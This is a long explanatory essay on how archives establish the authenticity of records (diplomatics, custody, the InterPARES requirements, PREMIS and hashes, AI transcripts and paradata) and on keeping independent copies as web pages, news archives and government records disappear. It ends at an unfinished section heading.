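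Mabillon compared many charters and described their materials, handwriting, Latin, stock phrases, dates, seals and witnesses. A scholar could then check a doubtful charter against these features. A charter dated 650 but written in a script first used around 800 could not be the original. It might still be a later copy made in good faith, so the scholar had to look further before calling it a forgery. Mabillon had an interest in defending Benedictine charters, but he printed engravings of the documents so that readers could make the comparison themselves, and Papebroch accepted his argument.

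The method is weaker against a forger who has studied the rules, and a forger with AI no longer needs to study them. A language model can imitate the layout and phrasing of a 1980s ministry letter in seconds, so a convincing style is now poor evidence that a letter is genuine. Mistakes can still expose a forgery. A memo dated 1987 can't be genuine if it mentions a department the government created in 1992.

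### Keeping one creator's records together

A fonds is all the records that one person or organisation made or received in the course of its work. The French interior ministry instructed archivists in 1841 to keep each fonds together instead of sorting its papers by subject. Archivists still follow this rule, known as *respect des fonds*.

Suppose a note signed by a minister in 1987 reads only "No objection. Proceed." In the ministry's file, it comes after an engineer's warning about a reactor valve and before a contract to keep the valve in service. If an archivist moved the note to a folder of ministers' signatures, nobody could tell what the minister had approved. *The Paper Chase*, an article from 1974, adds that a whole file may be fully understandable only alongside the office's other files.

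The surrounding papers also make forgery harder. Someone who inserts a false letter into a numbered file has to find a number for it, and may have to alter the register of incoming mail and the office's reply. InterPARES, the research project on electronic records, uses the term "archival bond" for the link between a record and the others from the same activity.

### Custody as a reason for trust

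The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson set out the best-known argument for relying on custody in a 1922 manual. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) explains that Jenkinson valued records because officials made them to get work done, without thinking of historians, which made the records impartial about questions historians asked later. The officials then kept the records for their own use and passed them to their legitimate successors. Jenkinson concluded that archives are "free from the suspicion of having been tampered with" (quoted in Murray and Sternfeld).

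The reasoning behind this, as the Society of American Archivists summarises it, is that an organisation that depends on its records has an interest in protecting them. A council that let people alter its tax ledger, for example, would soon send out the wrong bills. But impartial records can still be false, as the minister's lie about the missing safety report showed. Jenkinson's argument supports the claim that the letter in the file is the one the ministry sent.

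Jenkinson also thought archivists should not choose which records to keep, because nobody could predict what historians would want and the choice would introduce bias. Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives considered this impractical. According to Tschan, the federal government produced seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its earlier history. Schellenberg wanted archivists to select the records with lasting research value, an idea Jenkinson called "dangerous".

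Modern archives have had to choose which records to keep, so the committee should ask how they chose. If an archive kept every planning file but only one in 50 letters from residents, a count of the surviving letters would badly understate public concern. The committee could multiply the count by 50 to estimate how many were sent if the archive kept every fiftieth letter, but not if an archivist kept the most interesting ones.

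### The InterPARES requirements

Jenkinson wrote about paper, but on a computer system an employee can often change a file without leaving any visible mark. InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) therefore lists the evidence an archive needs before it can presume that digital records are authentic. This evidence has to establish each record's identity and integrity.

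There are eight benchmark requirements, A.1 to A.8, for the organisation that created the records. A.1 covers the details that should stay linked to each record. For identity, these are:

- the author, the writer who worded the record, the holder of the account that sent it, and the addressee
- the matter it concerns
- the dates on which someone wrote, sent, received and filed it
- its link to related records, such as a file code
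- any attachments.

To assess a record's integrity, the archive needs to know which office handled it, which office was responsible for the official copy, what kinds of notes people added later, and what technical changes the files went through.

The author and writer can be different people. If a clerk drafts a letter for the mayor, the mayor is the author and the clerk is the writer. The 2002 list has no entry for a language model that drafted the words, because it defines the writer as a person with the authority to word the record. An archive that wants to help people study AI's influence would have to add such an entry.

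The other seven requirements concern the organisation's procedures. In an invented example, a town council near the reactor transfers its minutes and emails from 2015 to 2022 to the county archive. The committee wants them as evidence of how councillors and residents discussed the reactor before AI assistants were common. The archive might assess them like this:

| Requirement | Minutes | Email |
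|---|---|---|
| A.1 Identifying details linked to each record | Met | Partly met: names and dates, but no file codes |
| A.2 Control over who can create, change, move or delete records | Met: only the clerk could edit them, and a log shows each change | Missing: staff could delete messages without a trace |
| A.3 Protection against loss and corruption | Met: nightly backups | Partly met: the council kept email backups for only 90 days |
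| A.4 Protection against ageing media and software | Met | Partly met: the council planned its 2018 change of email system but did not check the results |
| A.5 A set form for each kind of record | Met: a standard template | Partly met: standard fields, but no rules for using them |
| A.6 Rules for authenticating records, where needed | Met: the chair signs the minutes at the next meeting | Not needed |
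| A.7 A rule identifying the official copy | Met: the signed copy | Missing: one message may be in a dozen mailboxes |
| A.8 Transfer of the documents needed to understand the records | Partly met: some reports are missing | Missing: no list of who used the shared addresses |

Missing context can matter more than it seems. InterPARES gives the example of a mailing list whose members change. If a 2019 email told "all councillors" about a leak, the archive can show who was told only if it also has the mailing list as it stood that day.

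The more of the benchmark requirements an organisation meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic. The council's minutes therefore deserve a strong presumption and its emails a weak one. InterPARES sets no pass mark and doesn't weight the requirements, so two archivists could reasonably disagree about a borderline collection, though they could identify which requirement they disagreed about.

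### Verifying a doubtful record

When the presumption is weak, the archive has to examine the records and look for evidence elsewhere, which InterPARES calls verification. Suppose the council's email includes a message from March 14, 2019, in which the mayor tells the clerk to leave a resident's question about radiation readings out of the minutes.

The archive could look for the same message in the clerk's mailbox and on old backup tapes, and check any register of correspondence and the system's logs. It could look for mistakes in the text, such as a job title that did not exist yet, and ask the clerk about it. If the message is on a backup tape that an outside contractor has held since April 2019, a recent forgery is very unlikely. If the only copy is in the mayor's mailbox, the archive may have to leave the question open.

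Even a genuine email would not show that the clerk obeyed. To learn whether the minutes omit the question, the committee would have to compare them with a recording of the meeting or ask people who were there.

### The archive's own obligations

InterPARES is stricter about what happens after the transfer. An archive has to meet all three baseline requirements before it can vouch for its copies:

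- **B.1:** The archive controls how it transfers, stores and copies the records. This includes unbroken custody, security procedures that staff monitor, and checks that copying leaves the content and essential form unchanged.
- **B.2:** The archive documents each copying process, including the date, the person responsible, how the copies relate to the records it received, and the effect on their form, content and use. If it knows a copy is incomplete, it has to say so where readers can easily find out.
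- **B.3:** The archive's description of the collection explains the context of the records and the changes they have undergone since their creation.

Suppose the county archive converts the council's email to a newer format and the software drops the names of people who received blind copies. The archive can still meet B.2 if it records the loss and tells readers. If it does not document the conversion, it fails B.2 and cannot properly certify the converted emails, even if every word survived.

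A stricter standard makes sense for the archive because it can control its own procedures, though it can do nothing about the council's careless deletion rules in 2017.

### How a record survives when its bits change

InterPARES lets a record's bits change as long as its essential message does not, but what counts as essential depends on the record. For most emails, a plain-text copy is enough if it includes the author, recipients, date and content, while a copy of a map may need to keep the colours because they may be part of the message.

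MacNeil, in *Providing Grounds for Trust II*, explains why InterPARES did not require identical bits. People cannot read the bits on a disk directly, so software has to turn them into a document on a screen, and it may display the document wrongly even if the bits are stored perfectly. The project concluded that an archive can preserve only the ability to reproduce a digital record. It proposed extending the unbroken chain of custody to a "chain of preservation", which covers storing, retrieving and displaying the record as well as holding it.

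A hash check answers a different question, as some changes to the council's files would show:

| What happens | Hash | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The archive converts the minutes from an old Word file to PDF, with the same words and layout | Different | Intact |
| The archive converts a coloured map of evacuation zones to shades of grey | Different | Lost, if readers can no longer tell the zones apart |
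| Someone deletes "not" from a resolution | Different | Lost |
| A letter from 2019 has an automatic date field, so it shows today's date when someone opens it | Same | Lost on the screen |

The hash doesn't detect the false date, and a person comparing documents by eye could easily miss one deleted word among thousands of pages, so the archive needs both checks. It should use hashes to check that nothing has changed between conversions. At each conversion, it should compare the content before and after, then record a new hash.

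MacNeil also distinguishes authenticity from authentication, an official declaration that a record is authentic at a particular moment. The project treated a digital signature as equivalent to a medieval ruler's seal.

### Recording each change with OAIS and PREMIS

Archives use two standards to organise this documentation. The Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a model developed by space agencies and now an international standard, describes what an archive has to do and what information it needs. PREMIS lists the details to record about each file and everything that happens to it. Murray and Sternfeld trace PREMIS to a library working group that met from 2003 to 2005.

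In OAIS terms, the council sends a submission package containing the files and their documentation. The archive turns this into an archival package, which includes the records' origins and history, their relation to other records, their identifiers, the access rules, and hashes or similar checks. When the committee asks for the minutes, the archive makes a dissemination package, which may contain only a PDF and a short description.

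PREMIS describes files and other digital objects, the events that affect them, the people or programs responsible, and the rights that apply. The entries for one conversion might look like this:

| PREMIS entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Original object | Word file of the minutes for March 14, 2019, with its format and hash |
| Event | Conversion to a new format on June 3, 2026, at 10:42 |
| Agents | The archivist who ran the conversion, and the program and its version |
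| Outcome | Text unchanged; comments in the margin lost |
| New object | PDF with its own hash and a link to the Word file |

A later reader can follow these entries back from the PDF to the file the council sent. If the archive kept the Word file, the reader can also look for the missing comments. But the entries are only as trustworthy as the people and systems that write them. An archivist with enough access could replace a file and add a false entry to explain the new hash, so someone outside the archive should also hold the original hashes.

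OAIS also distinguishes a new version, which the archive makes by converting a package to keep it readable, from a new edition, which it makes by deliberately improving or adding to the package. Converting an old audio file to a current format would create a version, while adding an AI-generated transcript would create an edition, because the council never made that transcript.

Murray and Sternfeld point out that this documentation rarely follows a file out of the archive. Someone can download a PDF and post it without its history, even though the archive's entries remain correct. Content Credentials could help by letting the archive sign each copy it releases and state that the copy came from its collection. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) reports that archivists are asking whether this could certify that a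 copy is accurate and complete, or protect the authenticity of a record with passages blacked out. A signature could show that the archive released the blacked-out version, but not that it had good reasons for hiding those passages.

### Objections to relying on custody

An organisation that wants to protect its records may also want to destroy the embarrassing ones. As British rule ended in many colonies, officials burned some sensitive files and sent others to Britain. In 2011 the Foreign Office acknowledged that it still held thousands of the files sent to Britain. They had always stayed in official hands, but historians had worked for decades without them. Unbroken custody made the surviving files more credible, but the record was still incomplete because officials had burned the rest.

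Archivists reply that destroying records often leaves evidence, such as gaps in a numbered series, register entries for files that no longer exist, or copies held by the recipients of letters. A careful official can remove some of this evidence too. Improper destruction is easier to detect if the organization that creates the records must follow a published schedule for destroying them and list what it destroys, because a missing file that isn't on the list is then suspicious.

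A government can also take control of the archive itself. In the Soviet Union the state treated all archives as one state collection and valued records by how well they fitted the official history. Unbroken custody doesn't protect records if the custodian tampers with them. In that case, other institutions need to hold copies, or at least hashes. Murray and Sternfeld describe ARCHANGEL, a project from 2017 to 2019 in which the British National Archives and its partners tested a shared ledger of hashes across several archives. They found it technically feasible, but every participant needed staff and equipment to keep it running.

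Critics also object that archives reflect power. A council's files show what officials thought worth writing down, and residents appear mainly when they complain, apply for something or break a rule. Someone who worried about the reactor but never contacted the council would not appear in them. Canadian archivists responded to part of this problem by collecting private papers in the same institutions as government records, and many communities have started their own archives. These collections include people whom the council ignored, but someone still chose what to keep.

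Jenkinson's claim of impartiality is also weaker now than it was in 1922. Many officials know that journalists can request their emails, so they may write with the public in mind or use the phone for anything awkward. The council's email can be authentic and still give a misleading impression of what councillors said in private.

Leaking a document breaks its chain of custody. If the committee accepted only records with an official history, a government could keep evidence of wrongdoing out of the baseline by never transferring it. Under the InterPARES approach, the committee can still consider a leaked collection, but the presumption of authenticity is weak, so the committee has to verify the collection by other means.

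Email sometimes makes this possible. Many mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages to help others detect spam. In 2016 outsiders used such signatures to confirm that some of the emails WikiLeaks published from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, were unaltered. The method works only on messages that still have a valid signature, and it can't reveal which emails a leaker left out. Many of these signatures also used 1024-bit RSA keys, which a well-funded forger could now break.

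Custody of a web page copy usually begins when someone captures the page. The archive can document what it received from the website and what it has done with the copy since, but it can't vouch for what happened to the page before the capture.

### AI-generated descriptions and transcripts

Archives have far more material than their staff can describe, and AI can help them write catalogue entries, transcribe recordings and identify what is in pictures. Without this help, the committee might never find the council meeting at which residents discussed the reactor. But if the committee found the meeting this way, it would be relying on a recent model's account of an older record.

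A three-hour meeting at 150 words a minute contains 27,000 words. If a transcription program gets 4% of them wrong, the transcript has 1,080 errors. Most may be harmless, but one missing "not" could reverse a councillor's recorded position on a reactor. An archive should therefore keep the recording and present the transcript as a finding aid, labelled with its date and the model's name.

Catalogue descriptions need even more care. InterPARES notes that once a digital record exists only as copies, the archive's description becomes the main source on how the record has changed. The description is also a statement that the collection's records, as a group, are authentic and belong together. If a language model drafts the description and invents a plausible transfer from the council in 2019, readers may accept a false custody history. Staff should write the custody history from the transfer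 documents or check each fact against them.

Libraries can already disclose machine help in their catalogues. Murray and Sternfeld mention a field in MARC, the standard catalogue format, that can show whether a program generated some or all of an entry. A reader who sees this disclosure knows to check the entry against the record.

AI could also repair some of the gaps in the council's email. *Artificial intelligence at the service of digital archives* (Allegrezza, 2025) examines the use of AI to reconstruct groups of related records and add to their metadata. A model might guess from the text and recipients that 300 unfiled messages belonged to one planning case. This would make them easier to find but would not recover the archival bond, because the council never filed those messages together. The archive should label the grouping as a guess and preserve the original arrangement.

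### Documenting how the AI tool worked

Archivists use the word paradata for information about how someone created or processed a record, including the tools and people involved. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) traces the term to the sociologist Mick Couper, who saw in the late 1990s that computerised surveys could record keystrokes and mouse movements as well as answers. Researchers now use similar information to detect AI agents in surveys, as in the typing test from the comparison of seven survey platforms.

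For the council transcript, useful paradata would include:

- the recording's hash and the date of transcription
- the program, the model version and its settings
- how accurate it was on a sample that a person checked
- who corrected the transcript, and which parts they listened to
- the archive's policy on when staff may use the tool.

A reader can use the accuracy result to estimate how far to trust the passages that nobody checked. The policy explains why staff used the tool. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, calls this second kind of information organisational paradata, a category that also includes staff training and impact assessments. A log from the program would not record whether the archivist knew that the model made more errors with local accents.

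Some researchers think the word "paradata" is unnecessary. Cameron and colleagues cite Mark Mudge, who works on digital images of cultural heritage and described the boundary between paradata and metadata as a "distinction without a difference". Mudge still wanted people to document the process, but preferred to call this information provenance. An archive could put much of it in PREMIS, so it matters little what staff call it. The term may still be useful as a reminder to record how a tool worked as well as what it produced.

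Recording a model's name is less useful if nobody can run the model again. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* notes that preserving an AI system means preserving the model, its training data and the software it depends on, and that little work has been done on this. A county archive can't store a commercial company's model, but it can keep the recording, the model's raw output and the corrected transcript, so later readers can at least see which words a person changed.

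Murray and Sternfeld warn that detailed paradata may also expose staff members or sensitive information about a community, especially if someone combines it across many collections. The archive could publish the corrector's role but keep the name in its internal files.

### InterPARES Trust AI

The current phase of InterPARES, InterPARES Trust AI, runs from January 2021 to December 31, 2026, according to Uppsala University's *InterPARES Trust AI*. Duranti, who leads the project, reported that it had 101 partner organisations in 42 countries. Murray and Sternfeld counted nearly 50 studies that it had released by February 2026.

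One study looked at a "digital twin" of buildings at Carleton University in Canada. A digital twin is a computer model that sensors keep up to date. The researchers found many separate systems that were connected but had no common management. Much of the information kept changing, so nobody could preserve it as it was. Several organisations each had authority over their own system, and none was clearly responsible for keeping records of the whole.

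Duranti concludes that archives need evidence of the steps between an AI system's input and its decision, and of how those steps are connected. Suppose the council uses AI to sort residents' complaints about the reactor, and an official closes a complaint that the system marked as unimportant. A useful record would include the complaint, the system's rating, what the official saw, and whether the official could overrule that rating. If the file contains only the word "closed", a later reader cannot tell how much human judgment went into the decision.

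The law may not ensure that such records exist. In *Navigating accountability*, Cameron, Franks and colleagues (2025) examined AI laws and guidance from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Singapore. They found that these texts describe activities that imply record-keeping, such as assessing an AI system, but can leave it unclear which documents an organisation has to keep. An archivist might therefore have to ask the council specifically for its test results and logs before someone deletes them.

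These studies are better at identifying what to document than at showing how well AI performs archival work. For example, Duranti's 2025 overview gives no error rates for AI-written descriptions. An archive deciding whether to use a tool would still need to test it on its own records.

### The 2026 call to action

Since January 2025 the Library of Congress has led a group of American librarians, archivists and government staff who study Content Credentials and related methods. Murray and Sternfeld wrote the group's call to action, which Sternfeld announced on February 9 in *Announcing White Paper Release* (2026). They want libraries, archives and museums to pay for research, work together, press technology companies to meet archives' needs, and publish results quickly, including failures.

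Murray and Sternfeld take no position for or against using AI in archives, and offer general direction instead of a procedure. Among other risks, they warn that archives may come to depend on commercial systems that their staff don't understand. Such an archive could lose control over how it verifies or moves its records. They also want people to remain involved in the checking. Software can show that a signature is valid, but it takes someone who knows the collection to notice that a restored photograph has gained a detail that was never there.

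The group sent the C2PA coalition a list of archivists' needs, along with comments on the Content Credentials specification, and a later version included some of its suggestions. According to New Zealand's National Digital Forum, the group is now preparing tiered recommendations. Tiers could help a county archive with two employees, which can't do everything the Library of Congress can.

The Trust in Archives Initiative (TAI, 2026) offers small archives templates for documenting provenance and evaluating offers from AI companies. It also helps them set a boundary between restoring a record and using AI to generate new material. Removing hiss from the recording of the 2019 council meeting would normally count as restoration, but having a model fill in an inaudible sentence would not. The county archive should mark that gap in the transcript as inaudible.

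## Keeping copies outside any one owner's control

The county archive could document every conversion of the council's minutes and still lose all the minutes in a flood, and no one could recover them from a published hash.

Whoever holds the only copy of a record decides who sees it. Suppose a ministry promised on its website in 2019 to close a reactor by 2030, then later deleted the page. If the ministry has the only copy, it can refuse to release it or take two years to find it. A committee checking the promise needs a copy that the ministry can't delete or withhold.

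### How much of the web has disappeared

Pew Research Center's 2024 study *When Online Content Disappears* sampled about 90,000 pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023 and tested whether they would open in October 2023. A quarter no longer existed, including 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. Almost two-thirds of the missing pages were on websites that still worked.

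Pew also found at least one broken link on 21% of government pages, most often on city government pages, and in the references of 54% of English Wikipedia articles. Social media posts disappear faster. Of nearly 5 million tweets, 18% were no longer public within three months.

These figures are conservative, because Pew counted a page as missing only if it returned one of nine definitive error codes. Pew also did not check whether the surviving pages had changed. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites Massicotte and Botter's 2017 study of doctoral theses, which found that 23% of the links were dead and about half showed signs of changed content. A changed page can mislead the committee more than a missing one, because nothing warns the reader of the change.

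Web archives have saved some of what disappeared. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked Pew's 5.4 million addresses against the Wayback Machine. It found that 26% of the addresses were dead on the live web, including 16% that the Wayback Machine had copied and about 10% that were missing from both. Another 18% were still online but had no copy in the Wayback Machine, and could be lost if they went offline. These figures overstate the Archive's coverage for recent years, because the Wayback Machine has imported pages from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample.

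Even a large crawl misses many pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) examined 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021. About 27% of addresses changed each year, and the average crawl captured an estimated 46% of the pages it could have reached. So if the committee cannot find a page in a web archive, that is poor evidence that the page never existed.

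### How a web archive saves and replays a page

A web archive uses a crawler, a program that requests a page much as a browser does, saves what the server sends, and follows links to more pages. The archive stores each reply with its address and the time of capture. The Wayback Machine puts that time in the address of its copy as 14 digits, so 20190314093000 means 9:30 a.m. Universal Time on March 14, 2019.

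A web page usually consists of many files, including text, images and scripts, and the crawler has to request each one. When a reader opens the saved page, the archive finds the capture closest to the requested date and changes its links to point to other saved files. The reader's browser then reassembles the page.

The result can differ from what people saw in 2019 for several reasons:

- The parts may come from different days. If the crawler saved an article about the reactor in March but first saved its radiation chart in July, the replay may show July's chart beside March's text, a combination that no reader ever saw.
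- The website may have shown people different versions according to their location, device or account. The crawler received only one.
- A script may run again during the replay and insert today's date, or fail because it needs a server that no longer exists.
- The crawler may have received a login page or an error message instead of the article.

Archived copies of web pages can be incomplete. *PixelConfig* (2026) looked for Meta's tracking script on 1,000 popular websites and 1,000 health websites, then checked the latest Wayback Machine copies. The script was on 101 of the live popular sites but in only 50 of their copies, and on 72 of the live health sites but in only 43 of their copies. Some sites may have added it after their last capture. In eight of the 80 mismatches the archive had saved an error page, and in four it had saved only its own toolbar. Although a missing script matters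 little to someone reading an article, it would matter to someone studying how the page tracked or targeted its readers.

When the committee builds its baseline from before ChatGPT, it should select pages by the date an archive captured them and ignore the date printed on the page. If a newspaper dates an article 2019 and the archive first captured it in 2024, the copy shows only what the article said in 2024. The newspaper could have rewritten it with an AI assistant in between. The capture date comes from the archive's own systems, so a capture by a second archive, or a hash published at the time, would make it more secure.

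### Why news publishers block the Internet Archive

Many news stories are kept in only one archive, or in none. In *The Wayback Machine is now much larger* (2025), WS-DL, a research group at Old Dominion University, looked for copies of 4,116 stories that four Arabic and English-language news outlets published between 1999 and 2022. It found no copies of 45% of them in the archives it searched. For 95% of the remaining 2,269, the only archive with a copy was the Internet Archive. The sample covers few outlets, and national archives might do better with their own countries' news, but the results suggest that news archiving depends heavily on one nonprofit in California.

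That nonprofit is now losing access to much of the press. In late 2025, the *New York Times* began what it calls "hard blocking" of the Archive's crawlers, refusing their requests outright. Most other publishers use robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks named crawlers to stay away. A January investigation by Nieman Lab, a publication that covers journalism, found 241 news sites turning away at least one of the Archive's crawlers, as summarised in its *The Weekly Wrap* (2026). About 80% of those sites belonged to one company, USA Today Co.

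Deck and Tameez (2026) reported in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* that the count had reached 382 sites by May, including 342 local ones. The count rose partly because the reporters added crawler names to their search and checked more sites by hand. Some publishers had also blocked crawler names that the Wayback Machine doesn't use, according to its director, Mark Graham. The count is therefore a better measure of how many publishers want to keep the Archive out than of how many pages it has lost.

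The publishers mainly fear that AI companies they have blocked will take their articles from the Archive instead. In The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, a *Times* spokesperson said AI companies were already illegally using *Times* content from the Archive to compete with the newspaper. The *Guardian*'s head of licensing, Robert Hahn, was most worried about the Archive's API, which lets software request data in bulk. He considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky", according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

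Publishers also have financial reasons to block archives. *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive* (2026) points out that publishers want to sell their back catalogues to AI companies, and that readers can use archived copies to get around paywalls. An AI company has less reason to pay for articles it can copy elsewhere.

There is little evidence that AI companies have taken publishers' articles from the Wayback Machine. The Next Web cites a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis that found Internet Archive data in major AI training sets, but no publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this happened to its articles. Such copying would be hard for publishers to detect, though, because it would appear in the Archive's logs instead of their own. Publishers also cannot attach conditions to the archived copies, because a publisher's robots.txt file applies only to its own website.

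Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the concerns were "understandable, but unfounded". The Archive limits how fast anyone can request pages, filters traffic and watches for new kinds of scraping. These measures make bulk copying harder, but the Archive cannot promise that they will stop every AI company. Tighter limits would hinder researchers like the committee's staff, who may need thousands of pages.

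The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. In March 2026 it argued that web archiving is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. It compared archiving to Google's copying of whole books to make them searchable, which courts allowed. The comparison is reasonable, but in 2024 an appeals court rejected the Archive's fair-use defence for lending scanned books. Even if EFF is right about web pages, a right to copy a page doesn't oblige the publisher to send it.

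EFF's stronger argument is that the Archive helps hold newspapers accountable, because they edit and remove stories, sometimes without telling readers, and the Archive often has the only evidence of the earlier version. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles in the Archive.

The blocks also distort later measurements. Mike Masnick warned in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* that future historians will find content farms and conspiracy sites from 2025 but not the *Times*. A committee measuring AI's influence could mistake the effect for a change in how people write. In a hypothetical case, a crawler can reach 100 pages, 24 of which contain AI text. If the publishers of 20 human-written pages then block it, the AI share of its collection rises from 24% to 30%, although nobody has written anything new.

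### Closed and delayed copies

An archive can keep a page without showing it to everyone, which would meet many of the publishers' objections. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), the *Guardian*, for example, does not block the Internet Archive's crawler but keeps its articles out of the API and the Wayback Machine's public interface. The Archive can presumably still save them.

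British law lets six libraries collect UK websites, but people generally have to visit a reading room to see the copies. Academic publishers deposit journals with CLOCKSS, a network of libraries that keeps the copies closed and opens a title to everyone only when no publisher provides it any longer. News publishers could accept similar terms, though agreement is easier to reach for journals because the universities that pay for them insist on preservation.

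An anonymous reader of Masnick's article suggested another option: publishers could send the Archive a private feed that stays closed for a set period. A year's delay would protect subscriptions, since few people pay to read last year's news, but it would not protect the back catalogues that publishers hope to sell to AI companies. Those publishers might want the copies kept closed for decades.

Closed copies would be enough for the committee if the library let the committee's staff read them. Distrustful outsiders would find it harder to repeat the work, though the library could help them by publishing each article's hash on the day the article arrives.

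There is no public sign of a settlement yet. Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 people signed a petition asking the three publications to end their blocks. In late June, the Internet Archive was still answering questions about the blocks on its help page. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, that the three publishers had joined a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. Such standards could treat preservation separately from AI training. But if AI companies start paying well for old articles, publishers will have even more reason to keep free copies away from them.

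### Official pages and datasets

Governments can remove their own records from public view. At the end of January 2025, US agencies began taking down web pages and datasets to comply with new executive orders on gender and diversity. The *New York Times* counted more than 8,000 missing pages within days. In February a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore some of them, and some came back with a government notice rejecting their content. An agency may still have an internal copy of a page it removed, but outsiders have no quick way to see that copy or compare it with what the public read.

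The End of Term Archive, a partnership of libraries and the Internet Archive, has copied federal websites around the end of each presidential term since 2008. The Internet Archive describes several rounds of copying for 2024 and 2025, beginning before the election and ending after the inauguration. This schedule is valuable because the partners copied many pages before anyone knew which ones the new administration would remove. Graham admitted that "no matter how much planning we always wind up missing material".

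In February 2025 the Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School released a copy of data.gov, the federal government's catalogue of public data. The copy contained more than 311,000 datasets and took up about 16 terabytes. The lab also wrote software that can sign and timestamp each package, so a later reader can check that a dataset is the one Harvard saved. To check that the agency published the same data, the reader has to rely on Harvard's account of the download or compare the dataset with someone else's copy.

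Data.gov often links to files and tools on other websites. If an entry leads to a searchable database, a copy of the entry page will not include everything in the database. Rescuing a dataset also doesn't keep it up to date. If an agency ends an annual survey of attitudes to energy after 2024, a library can preserve the existing results, but somebody else would have to pay for interviews in 2025.

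### Registers that change between releases

A government can also publish a record every year, leave the old files online, and still make it hard to follow what happened. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) studied the yearly list in which American agencies describe their uses of AI. The list grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, while the number of fields rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36. In 2025 the government dropped a question about whether an AI system could act without direct human involvement.

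Entries had no permanent identifiers, so the researchers had to match them by name and description, with a person checking the doubtful pairs. They linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025, but could have missed systems that agencies had renamed or merged.

In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the matched uses as affecting people's rights or safety. By 2025, 44 of these were outside the new "high-impact" category, so agencies no longer had to answer questions about matters such as monitoring and appeals. Agencies put 16 of the 44 in a category that required a written justification. They labeled the other 28 "not high-impact", which required none, and gave no explanation for 18 of those. Changing the label also removed the evidence readers would need to judge whether it was right.

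Some details disappeared even where the question stayed the same. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' medical conditions and social history, and said the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left those answers blank. Someone who read only the newest release could not tell that the department had ever given them.

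Some of the changes increased openness. The Justice Department left a question about personal information blank for every relevant entry in 2024 and answered it for every one in 2025. Das and colleagues relied on what agencies published and did not observe how the agencies used the systems, so a blank may reflect careless form-filling. They recommend that the government keep a version history and give a reason for every reclassification.

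The researchers could find these changes because the older files were still on government-controlled web pages. A committee that depends on such a register should save every release when it appears, along with the instructions explaining which questions were compulsory. Without the instructions, the committee might mistake a change in the form for an agency hiding something.

### How many copies are enough

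If each copy of a record has a 5% chance of being lost in a year, and three copies fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If there is also a 1% chance each year of one event that destroys all three, such as an administrator deleting the account that contains them, the chance of total loss rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01%, roughly 80 times as high.

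| Copies | Chance of losing all in one year | Over 30 years, if someone replaces lost copies every year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 79% |
| Three, fully independent | 0.0125% | 0.4% |
| Three that share a 1% risk | 1.01% | 26% |
| Six that share a 1% risk | 1.00% | 26% |
| Three, of which only two share the 1% risk | 0.06% | 1.9% |

If one event could destroy every copy of a record, going from three copies to six barely helps, but moving one copy beyond the reach of that event helps a great deal. The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true chance of a rare disaster, but the comparison holds whenever the shared risk is much larger than the chance of losing three copies to separate accidents.

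Replacing lost copies matters as much. If nobody checks the three independent copies for 30 years, each has a 79% chance of being lost, and the chance of losing all three is 48% instead of 0.4%.

To find shared risks, the committee could ask what single decision or failure would affect more than one copy:

- **Owners.** Three servers in one ministry give the minister one place to send a deletion order. Archive-It, a service that many libraries use to build web collections, belongs to the Internet Archive, so the Old Dominion researchers rightly counted the two as one.
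- **Countries.** A court or government can order every library within its jurisdiction to remove a document. A copy abroad avoids that order but becomes subject to another country's laws.
- **Funders.** Five university libraries may look independent, yet all five could stop maintaining their copies if they rely on the same research grant.
- **Software and suppliers.** A bug or a ransomware attack can damage every archive that runs the same program. Two libraries that rent storage from one cloud company also share that company's failures.

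A cyberattack in October 2023 took the British Library's web archive offline for months, and another in October 2024 interrupted the Wayback Machine for several days.

Copies can also share an origin. If Common Crawl captured a page in 2021 and the Wayback Machine imported that capture, the committee can find the page in two archives. A match between them is good evidence that neither has altered it since. But only one crawler visited the website, so the copies would match even if that crawler received an unusual version of the page.

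More copies mean more places from which private information can leak. The committee could encrypt its interview transcripts before sending them to other libraries, but if all the copies need the same secret key, losing it would make them all unreadable. One solution is to split the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it, and give each part to a different institution. The key could then be rebuilt even if two institutions lost their parts, and no two institutions could read the transcripts by combining theirs.

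### How LOCKSS compares and repairs copies

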